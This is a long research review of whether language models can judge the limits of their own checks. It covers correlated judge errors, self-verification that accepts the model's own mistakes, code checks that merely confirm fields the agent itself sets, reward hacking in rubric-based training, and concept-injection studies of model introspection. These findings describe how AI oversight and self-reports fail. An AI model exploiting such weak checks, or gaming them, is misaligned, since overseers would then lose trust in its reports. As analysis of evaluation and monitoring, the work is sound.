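The worry dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when Thomas Reid, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. In a more recent example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time she looks, she notes what the gauge reads and how full the tank is, which she knows only from the gauge. The two always agree, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

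The meeting agent could make Roxanne's mistake by auditing its store with its own rule. Every stored record would have a source, a date and no contradicting record, because the rule had already rejected any that didn't.

Some good evidence supports the premise that standards share faults, even across models that work quite differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, three inexpensive language models from 2026 repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. However, an "error" here means a disagreement with human raters, and most of the criteria were rating scales on which all of these models tended to be stricter than people,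 so part of the overlap may reflect shared strictness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, have the same developer or share an architecture.

### How much the argument leaves standing

Sharing faults is a matter of degree, and the argument needs the sharing to be complete. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks both accept a false claim:

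FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checks accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share that both checks would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to the correlation.

Across pairs drawn from 15 open models, the correlation for text answers was about 0.25. At that correlation, two checks that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8% of them, so the second check would catch 12 of every 20 errors the first one makes. It would catch none if the correlation were 1, as assumed in the regress argument, and 16 if the errors were independent. Two prompts to the same model may well share more errors than these separate models did. Gorbett and colleagues also studied true-or-false claims, while Rao and Callison-Burch's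 96% covers only confident errors on mostly subjective ratings, so the two results don't conflict.

Some faults can be found without a second standard for the subject. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, which is clear even without knowing any arithmetic. The meeting rule fails this kind of test. If "launch on 3 May" is put into one empty store and "launch on 10 May" into another, with the same source and date, the rule accepts both.

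Contradictions reveal only some of a model's errors. A model that accepts the false claim in a pair and rejects the true one is consistent, so its answers look just like correct ones. When Gorbett and colleagues removed the models' general bias towards "yes", contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. Contradictions would expose fewer of the errors in a check trained to be consistent.

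Running a check on planted flaws answers the argument more directly. The researcher knows the note is false because the researcher wrote it, and the log records the check's verdict. This doesn't involve the model's other standards, so the premise about their common source doesn't matter. Yin similarly argues that a chain of checks on checks can stop at a measurement or the result of running a program, because these don't go wrong in the same way as the model. Yin considers another language model's opinion external but not independent, and no more of a guarantee than the model's own word. That seems right about guarantees but too harsh about evidence, since a second check with typical correlations would catch more than half of the first one's errors.

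But somebody has to choose which flaws to plant. If the model chooses, it will plant only the kinds it can come up with, and every round of testing will miss the rest. Yin ran into a similar problem when the model under test also supplied the condition to verify. The checker verified that condition as given, though it might have been wrong.

The argument also requires too much. Knowing one fault in a standard doesn't require knowing all of them, just as a colour-blind person can learn of their condition from a test card while using the same eyes to read the results. If nobody could learn anything from a source before establishing that it was reliable, people couldn't trust their senses or memory either, because any attempt to establish their reliability would depend on another source that needed the same support. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was mostly optimistic that claims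 of reliability could be justified despite the circularity, though he later pointed out that a crystal-ball gazer could defend the crystal ball with the same kind of argument.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues, with qualifications, that trusting a questionable source about itself poses no special problem beyond that of trusting it at all. If he is right, a model's opinion of its own checks deserves roughly as much trust as the model has earned on other questions. Roxanne's procedure was worthless because it would have given the same result with a broken gauge. The planted-flaw test is informative because the system can do badly on it.

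The regress argument holds only as a narrower point about completeness. Even if every fault a system lists in its checks is real, its own judgment can't guarantee that the list is complete. The practical remedy is to have someone else plant some of the flaws, preferably someone who knows how meeting notes go wrong.

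## Whether models can tell what their checks can settle

To describe the limits of its checks, an agent has to recognise which of its rules a fixed check can settle. Code can settle "logs are kept for 24 months" in a few lines, but it can't settle "the disclosure is adequate", because somebody has to judge what counts as adequate. In *Not Self-Decidable* (October 2026), Anthony Rhodes of Confidential Core AI tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of condition apart.

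A single rule often contains both conditions that code can settle and conditions that need judgment. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline from two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" needs judgment. *Over-claiming* means treating a condition that needs judgment as one that code can settle. For example, code for "material" might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and nobody would notice because the verdict would look like any other. *Under-claiming* means sending a condition that code could settle to a judge, here a language model applying a criterion. Rhodes treats under-claiming as mainly a waste of money.

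It can also reduce accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model judges, found that all the judges it analysed had trouble checking a response's format, and it suggests using rules for that instead. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right on only 61.3% of criteria about ordering. This may be less of a problem now, since 17 of the 18 models Peng and colleagues tested scored above 90% on format in research reports.

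### Where four models draw the line

Rhodes collected 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees American brokers) and the rules of a deployed credit agent. Four models labelled each condition as checkable or as needing judgment. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B (both from 2024), a Claude Opus, and a Claude Sonnet that Anthropic has since retired. Repeating the task with other instructions and wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

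The measure of agreement between two models is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of conditions on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. On clear-cut conditions, such as simple format instructions, kappa was 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from regulatory text it was 0.20 to 0.50. The published counts for GPT-4o and Llama, the pair that agreed least, give this table:

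| | Llama: checkable | Llama: needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: checkable | 39 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: needs judgment | 106 | 84 |

They agree on 123 of 231 conditions, or 53%. Chance would give 42%, so kappa is 0.20.

Of the 41 conditions that GPT-4o calls checkable, 39 are also on Llama's much longer list, so the two models seem to order the conditions in a fairly similar way but put the cutoff in different places. Even if all 41 had been on Llama's list, kappa would have been only 0.23, because the lists differ so much in length.

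The cutoffs also move. The next table compares the labels with the supposedly correct ones:

| Model | Over-claims, regulation | Under-claims, regulation | Over-claims, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o classified 18% of the regulatory conditions and 85% of the credit agent's conditions as checkable, although the correct share is about two thirds in both. In signal detection terms, its criterion for answering "checkable" shifted from very strict to very lenient. Its sensitivity (d′) also fell, from about 1.6 to about 0.8, though these figures are rough because the first depends on a single over-claim.

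Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical. A rule against setting "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent names a database field, so checking it seems to require only looking up a value, but someone still has to judge whether the customer consented. A small reasoning model from 2025, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did no better even though it reasons before answering. It over-claimed on 41% of the judgment conditions in regulation and 92% of those in the agent's rules.

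A model's general description of how it handles doubtful cases would therefore be misleading. GPT-4o sent them to a judge when it read statutes but not when it read the credit agent's rules.

### How much weight the numbers bear

The 71% is 17 of 24 conditions, but the classification of most of those 24 is doubtful. The credit agent's documentation marks 20 of them as needing both code and judgment, and Rhodes counts those as judgment. A model that calls such a condition checkable is at least partly right. Only four conditions need judgment alone, and GPT-4o over-claimed on three of them and Opus on one. I don't much trust either the direction or the size of the shift, though I trust the direction more.

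A language model assigned the "correct" labels for the regulatory text. As a check, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels. Agreement between models was again poor (0.34 to 0.48), but this time every model under-claimed at a higher rate (45% to 85% of the checkable rules) than it over-claimed (3% to 18% of the others). The direction may differ because the items labelled here were whole rules, which code can seldom settle completely.

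The result of rewording can also be read in two ways. When Rhodes wrapped contested conditions in neutral phrases, GPT-4o changed its own label on 44% of them, compared with 7% of uncontested ones. Rhodes concludes that the labels don't reflect a property of the condition. But any judge with a cutoff will be least consistent on cases near it. A teacher who marks the same borderline essay twice may well give it two different grades, even if the grades do measure quality.

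More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. With a decision procedure and worked examples in the prompt, the share of conditions on which the four models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act but stayed at 33% for the credit agent's rules. Across the regulatory text, the models came to agree on 71 conditions they had disputed, but they were right on only 57.7% of them. Always answering "checkable" would have been right on 74.6% of those 71. With a different but equally correct set of worked examples, the models were right on 75.9% of the conditions they newly agreed on.

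All of this concerns conditions that somebody else wrote, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of self-knowledge. A bad score matters more, because a model that can't tell that a rule needs judgment will also fail to warn that its code for the rule checks something else.

### Running the check instead of asking about it

Rhodes next had a model write the code that each condition seemed to call for, and looked for a way to test whether the code really settled the condition. The obvious test was to compare the code's verdicts with those of another language model, used as a reference judge. If the two agreed on enough cases, the condition would count as checkable.

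On 173 conditions from the EU AI Act, code that agreed with the judge on practice cases also agreed with it on new ones. Agreement on new cases rose from 30% in the lowest group of conditions to 77% in the highest. The share of truly checkable conditions did not rise steadily across the groups, going from 56% to 75%, 63%, 62% and 79%.

Rhodes says this share does not change across groups. That slightly overstates the case, since the highest group does stand out, but much of its lead comes from conditions where the judge gave the same verdict on every case. Code can match a constant verdict without checking anything. The group had 16 such conditions out of 43, and all 16 were checkable. Among the other 27, the share was 67%, compared with 62% for all conditions where the verdicts varied.

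Comparing code with the judge can mislead, because agreement shows that the code reproduces the judge's verdicts, including any mistakes. Suppose the judge rates any disclosure that contains the word "conflict" as adequate. Code that searches for the word will agree with the judge every time, and it will look as if code can settle whether a disclosure is adequate.

Self-consistency failed as well. The code relies on a model to read facts off each record, such as whether the agent gave advice on restructuring a debt. If a "fact" is really a judgment, one might expect the readings to vary. Rhodes repeated each reading five times and tried to separate checkable conditions from the rest by how stable the readings were. The AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.48, so stability was no help. Nine of 13 checkable conditions had perfectly stable readings, and so did five of seven that needed judgment. The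 model was making the same judgment each time, like a model that always names the same wrong abbot. (With 20 conditions this is a small test, and the required output format may have left little room for variation.)

The procedure that Rhodes finally adopted alters the records and watches what the code does:

1. Several models label the condition, and those that all of them call checkable go first.
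2. A model writes the code, as a list of facts to read and a rule that combines them.
3. The procedure rejects code that hands the whole question back to a model as a single "fact".
4. It rejects code that reads fields the agent can write.
5. It changes values in the records and rejects code whose verdict never changes.
6. It rewords the records without changing their meaning and rejects code whose verdict does change.

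Every rejected condition goes to a judge. The consent rule fails the fourth step because the agent sets that field itself, so the code would only confirm what the agent entered. The meeting rule would fail the same step if the agent fills in the source and the date.

Rhodes tried this on the credit agent's 73 conditions, with 36 invented records. The four models had unanimously called 41 conditions checkable and were wrong about seven. The altered records exposed five of those seven errors, but the procedure admitted only 20 conditions in all, 17 of them correctly, so it must have dropped at least half of the 34 that the models had got right. The share of admitted conditions that were checkable rose only from 83% to 85%.

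So the case for running a check rests more on the argument than on this result. Steps 3 to 6 also can't show whether code tests everything the condition requires. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and its code covered only one.

### Judges that correct a bias somebody names

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. (This is not the Yin who wrote about chains of checks.) They gave judges pairs of answers and added something that might sway the choice. To test for authority bias, for example, they added invented citations to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. The judge gave a verdict, critiqued it for bias, and then decided again.

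They did this for seven biases with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B, both from 2026, and gpt-oss-120b, from 2025. The second verdicts were better in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. A judge can therefore find faults in its own verdicts, contrary to the strong form of the regress argument.

But the prompt named the bias, for example by warning about invented citations, so the judge didn't have to discover what was wrong with its standard. Yin and colleagues also tried Opus with a prompt that asked only about "any systematic bias", and call the result nearly as good. That is fair for some biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. But for the bias towards longer answers, the general prompt gained 0.8 points where the specific one gained 4.6, and for citations it gained 2.0 against 5.6. Across all seven biases, the general prompt's average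 gain was a little more than half that of the specific prompts. The scores also show only whether the final choice improved, not whether the critique identified the right bias.

On citations, Opus chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. The critique corrected 28 of these, while a warning before the first verdict corrected 62. Typically, the model recognised in its critique that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

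Describing the verdict in the prompt as the model's own rather than another model's made a difference of at most 0.8 points. The verdict was always Opus's, so this tests the effect of the description, not where the verdict came from. Still, it fits the idea that the critique comes from rereading the case, as any competent reader could.

### Checking one's own answers

When a model checks its own answer, it often just answers the question again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

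They were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even though nothing indicated who had written them. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. This is a kind of sensitivity to authorship, but it hurts users because it makes a model less likely to catch its own errors.

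Hiding the earlier answer didn't help much, because a model that solved the problem from scratch repeated its error, or made a compatible one, 79.0% of the time. Asking a narrower question helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues took two conflicting answers, worked out what in the image would distinguish them, and had a fresh copy of the model look for only that, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

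The value of a self-check also depends on what it replaces. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small models, none newer than early 2025, pick answers to multiple-choice questions and then judge each pick true or false. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B, the best of them:

| Source of confidence | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
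| The model checks its answer | 0.886 | 0.667 |
| Probability of the answer, summed over its tokens | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| The same, averaged per token | 0.555 | 0.593 |

The check is clearly worth having on science questions, but on misconceptions the summed score, which the model had already computed, does better. This comparison is slightly loose because the summed score sometimes picks a different answer. TinyLlama, a weaker model, scored 0.363 on misconceptions, so it endorsed its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. A likely reason, which Phalod offers only as an interpretation, is that a second look can reveal a slip in reasoning, while a false belief still looks as true as before.

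A fresh conversation may not make much difference either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors, all apparently produced by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model scored 28.6% when it reviewed them in a new session and 27.1% in the old one, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. That difference could easily be chance. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

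GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The records are also not fully reliable. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and the other same-model runs have no raw output to check.

### What repetition can and can't remove

The stable readings in the credit agent's checks are one case of a general problem. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two small models score their own solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Take one wrong solution and one right one, and let p be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. Then

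p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the systematic part of the error and p(1 − p) is the noise. If p is 0.5, the two parts are equal. Averaging many scores pushes p towards 0 for some pairs and towards 1 for others. At 1 the noise is gone and the model prefers the wrong solution every time.

Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that the systematic part makes up 91% to 99% of the error as the number of scorings grows. A high share is expected, since nearly all the error has to be systematic once the scores stop fluctuating. The remaining loss in accuracy is more informative. Even with their best method, the chosen solution was right 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than if the model had always picked a right solution when it had one.

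Repeated votes from one judge have the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors of repeated votes by Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97.

Changing the question is more informative than repeating it. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, MiniMax-M2.7 changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases. As with the pairs of opposite claims, one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever the verdict changes, so at least 7% of the model's verdicts across both orders are wrong. An agent could find a lower bound on its own judge's error rate in the same way.

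### Recurring errors in applying and writing criteria

Peng and colleagues found that judges applying written criteria repeatedly make two main kinds of mistake. A judge may accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or demand something the criterion doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also found that partly met criteria were the largest group of errors (36.0% of 53,447). It looked only at undeserved credit, so it could not have found judges that demand too much.

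Models differ a lot in which of these errors they make as judges. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, three strong models from the first half of 2026, errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on programming work. Peng and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as too strict about programming and too lenient about research, and Opus as roughly the reverse. A model that claims "my check demands too much" would therefore have to specify the kind of work, much as with GPT-4o and the two sets of rules.

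Some of the remaining errors are debatable. Two groups of human annotators agreed on 90.4% of the labels before settling their differences. Gemini's accuracy on research reports was 94.7%, about the same as the annotators'.

These judges all used criteria that people had written. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write their own checks, which are programs that decide whether an agent has done its task. The best of 19 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1 out of 100. Across the 19 models, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

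The programs tended to be too strict, while the models that judged their own answers about medical images were too lenient. An agent that uses both kinds of check would need a different warning for each. For example, a warning that the check may miss errors would be poor advice about a program that usually errs by rejecting correct work.

Models also leave things out when they write criteria in words. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method started from general criteria supplied by people and recovered 53.8% of the criteria people had written for the same tasks. In one example, the task was impossible, and the human criteria required a response to say so. The model's criteria checked for things like particular software libraries, so the judge preferred the wrong response. A list can make such gaps worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that naming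 what a judge should look at also permits it to ignore everything else.

### Which claims about limits have a test behind them

The evidence covers the grades of limitation claim very unevenly:

| Claim | Nearest existing test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "My check may miss errors" | None needed | |
| "My check cannot catch this kind of error" | Models sort other people's conditions into checkable and not | The model's own rules, and which errors get past them |
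| "My check wrongly accepts 8% of notes" | Researchers measure the error rates of judges and model-written programs | A prediction of the rate by the model |
| "This verdict is wrong" | Models recheck their own answers and verdicts | A prediction made before the check runs |

Researchers have tested claims about single verdicts the most. Models can make some of these claims correctly, and they do better when told what to look for. For claims about a *kind* of error, researchers have tested only a skill that such claims require, and older models were unreliable at it. A measured error rate shows how good a check is, but it isn't evidence that the model knows the rate.

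The missing tests would need little new material. *VerifierBench* already has programs by 19 models and valid solutions that those programs reject. A researcher could show each model one of its own programs and one by another model, and ask it to predict which valid solutions each will reject. If models predicted their own programs' mistakes better than other models did, that would be the first evidence that a model has information about its checks that a careful outside reader lacks.

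## Whether a report is caused by the state it describes

If a model did predict its own program's mistakes better than any outsider, the prediction might come from whatever makes its programs too strict. Or the model might have picked up a true description in training, such as "this model's programs reject valid work with unusual formatting", and be repeating it. To find out which, an engineer could retrain the model to write more lenient programs and see whether its predictions change too, an approach similar to the one Binder and colleagues used with GPT-4o.

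In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, which are now several generations old.

### A poem and a temperature

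In the first example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, none of which the model could do. Other parts correspond loosely to something real, since the rhymes in the opening lines do influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan reject the report because the model was by far most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

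The example they accept concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the probability of picking it at temperature T is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

When two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 55 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5. The model can't read the temperature, and its training text can't contain it because the user sets it for each request.

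Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". The temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer, so the causal condition holds. (They didn't measure how often such answers are right, and mention that some are wrong.)

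One objection is that anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess, so the model had no privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan reply that people may also learn about their own minds by applying to themselves the reasoning they use on others. They add that a model could write the sentence and reason about it in text that the user never sees. These replies may justify the word "introspection", but another model given the hidden text could judge the temperature equally well. The causal condition rules out the story about the poem, but a system can meet it just by reading its own output.

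### Adding a concept to the activations

A stricter test changes the internal state, leaves the text alone and checks whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this with a method called *concept injection*:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it responds.
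2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a list of numbers, v, that represents "bread".
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network.
4. Add a multiple of v to the model's activations h, so that they become h + αv, where α is the strength.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

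Lindsey tried 50 words on nine Claude models, the newest from August 2025. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before naming the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's publicly released models made no false reports in 100 trials, so their actual false-alarm rate is probably below 4%. The models therefore detect injections unreliably, but when they do report one, the report is evidence that an injection occurred.

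In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the response denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had clearly influenced the output, but the report didn't reflect it. At high injection strengths, the models often wrote about the concept and ignored the question.

Lindsey checked whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer "yes" by asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers at the strength used in the main test. To test whether a model claims to detect an injection just so it can write about the injected concept, another version of the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. But the ability depends a lot on the model being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model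 was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% under injection, but only two of the 50 responses gave any sign of recognising the concept.

The check for a bias towards "yes" is essential, because a smaller model fails it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. One injection raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when they asked whether a concept had been injected, and by 3.22 when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects correlated at 0.999 across all the layers and injection strengths they tried, so the apparent detection was entirely bias.

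Yet the same model could say where an injection was. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general bias towards "yes" can't help with that question. The ability disappeared when they injected the concept beyond the first few layers.

### When only the prompt pushes

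In Lindsey's test, every trial is either normal or has an injection, so a model could correctly report an injected thought by detecting the injection itself or by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to separate these explanations. They left the activations unchanged and put text before the question to push the model towards a concept, such as by telling it that it was obsessed with apples and couldn't stop thinking about them.

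Three of the five open models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, gave results broadly like Lindsey's on the original two kinds of trial, but all three also often reported an injection in the prompt-only trials. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials that had one, 48.5% of the prompt-only trials and none of the normal ones.

That result is a little unfair to Gemma, because its only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing". Somebody who has just read that they can't stop thinking about apples might reasonably choose the former. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the model could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B with one wording of the instructions:

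| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed with the prompt alone | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model was about as likely to attribute the irregularity to the prompt as to report an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports show that the model responds to something irregular, but that there is no evidence the reports track changes to the activations in particular.

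The table contains slight evidence that the model distinguished between the two kinds of interference. Among responses that reported either kind, the model chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a push from the prompt. But results varied so much between concepts that this difference may mean little.

The conclusion may also not apply to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because they had no access to its activations. They tested each model at the settings where it detected injections best. For Llama, that meant adding the concept at layer 2 of about 80. Lindsey's best results came from about two thirds of the way through the model. A change so close to the input resembles a change to the words, so the two could be harder to tell apart.

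In related work, Lindsey injected a concept into Claude models over an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked what word they were thinking about, and could also copy the sentence correctly when asked to repeat it, so they didn't simply confuse the injection with the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) sets a stricter test of this kind for models that also process images. To pass, a model must report the injection, name the concept as something it thought, and not claim to see it in the picture.

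### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

A model may report a change to its activations without having any information about what the change was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B (2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024). Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

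Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". If Qwen had partial information about the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Naming the right concept is also weak evidence, because adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" in any context. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the response began, models named the right concept far less often. Lindsey had seen something similar with vectors of random numbers, which don't represent any concept. Opus 4.1 needed a much stronger injection to detect these, did so in only 9 of 100 trials, and named words that followed no pattern.

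In another experiment, the concept appeared as an out-of-place word in the conversation before the question. For example, the model's reply was "Bread." where it would normally have agreed to take part with "Ok." Under injection, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and reports of an injection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, the odd word never led to a false report. This limits Singh and colleagues' explanation, since visibly odd text evidently wasn't enough to cause one. In their experiment, it took a long passage about being obsessed with something to produce false reports, although the models were also different.

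Some of the 53.9% detection rate is bias. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, it answered "yes" at many layers as often as it did about itself. They therefore concentrated on settings where the two rates differed. In one of these settings, the injected model still reported a feeling of having hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported an injection in itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so the controls don't explain all of its reports.

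### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B to find out how a disturbance becomes a report. They describe two groups of features, which are recurring patterns in the activations:

- "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default.
- "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond more strongly the larger the disturbance is, and suppress the gates.

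Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on the same set of gates. Naming the concept depends on mostly separate machinery in later layers. This arrangement fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding well, because information about which carrier responded could easily be lost at the gates.

Macar and colleagues also argue against explaining detection by a single internal direction that means "yes". If there were only one such direction, a vector and its opposite could not both push the model towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the result in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led to a report. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten tokens, if any, had received an injection.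 They too found separate components in three families of models. One small group of attention heads influences whether the model reports a change, and another, in a later layer, helps select the position.

The very low false-alarm rates seem to come from the training that follows the initial stage on general text. Before that later training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the published intermediate versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms almost vanished only after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

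Such training may teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model sometimes answers "No" even when information about the disturbance is present, and the absence of false alarms partly reflects a habit of answering "No".

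### A rule that reports tampering

Concept injection satisfies the condition of privileged access by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues argue that this still isn't enough for self-monitoring. They imagine a rule that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations goes above a threshold:

if ‖h‖ > τ, report tampering

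Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector h, and τ is the threshold. Injections often make activations larger, so the rule could be very accurate. The state it responds to causes its report, and nobody could reproduce the report by reading the text. But the rule only produces a sentence when ‖h‖ passes τ. This is no more monitoring than a model's judgment that a film review is negative, which also depends on activations.

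The missing element is a *second-order representation*, an internal state that represents something about another internal state and doesn't merely vary with it. Singh and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the bimetallic strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature doesn't help explain the thermostat unless the thermostat uses the bend as a stand-in for temperature. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its output by computing an answer and reading off a letter. If so, their models don't meet this standard.

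Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness: the report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not rely on the model reading its own output, and come from an internal representation *of* the state. The last is close to the criterion discussed here. Lindsey accepts that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for such a representation. The question "do you detect an injected thought?" is meant to require more than an impulse to say "bread", because the model has to turn that impulse into a "yes". But the threshold rule also turns a state into a "yes", so this extra step doesn't establish that the model represents the state.

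Singh and colleagues suggest some properties that would be better evidence, although none would be conclusive:

- The state responds to many relevant kinds of abnormality and not only to one.
- Other processes in the model use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to express doubt or change course.
- It can be separated from the cue that normally sets it off. If the cue is large activations, a researcher would test large activations without an intervention, and an intervention that doesn't enlarge them.

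Gemma's circuit is fairly broad, since many different concepts suppress the same gates. But Macar and colleagues describe its effect only on the answer to a question about injections, so there is no sign yet that the model uses it for anything else. And evidence carriers that respond more strongly to larger disturbances look rather like many threshold rules, each for a different direction.

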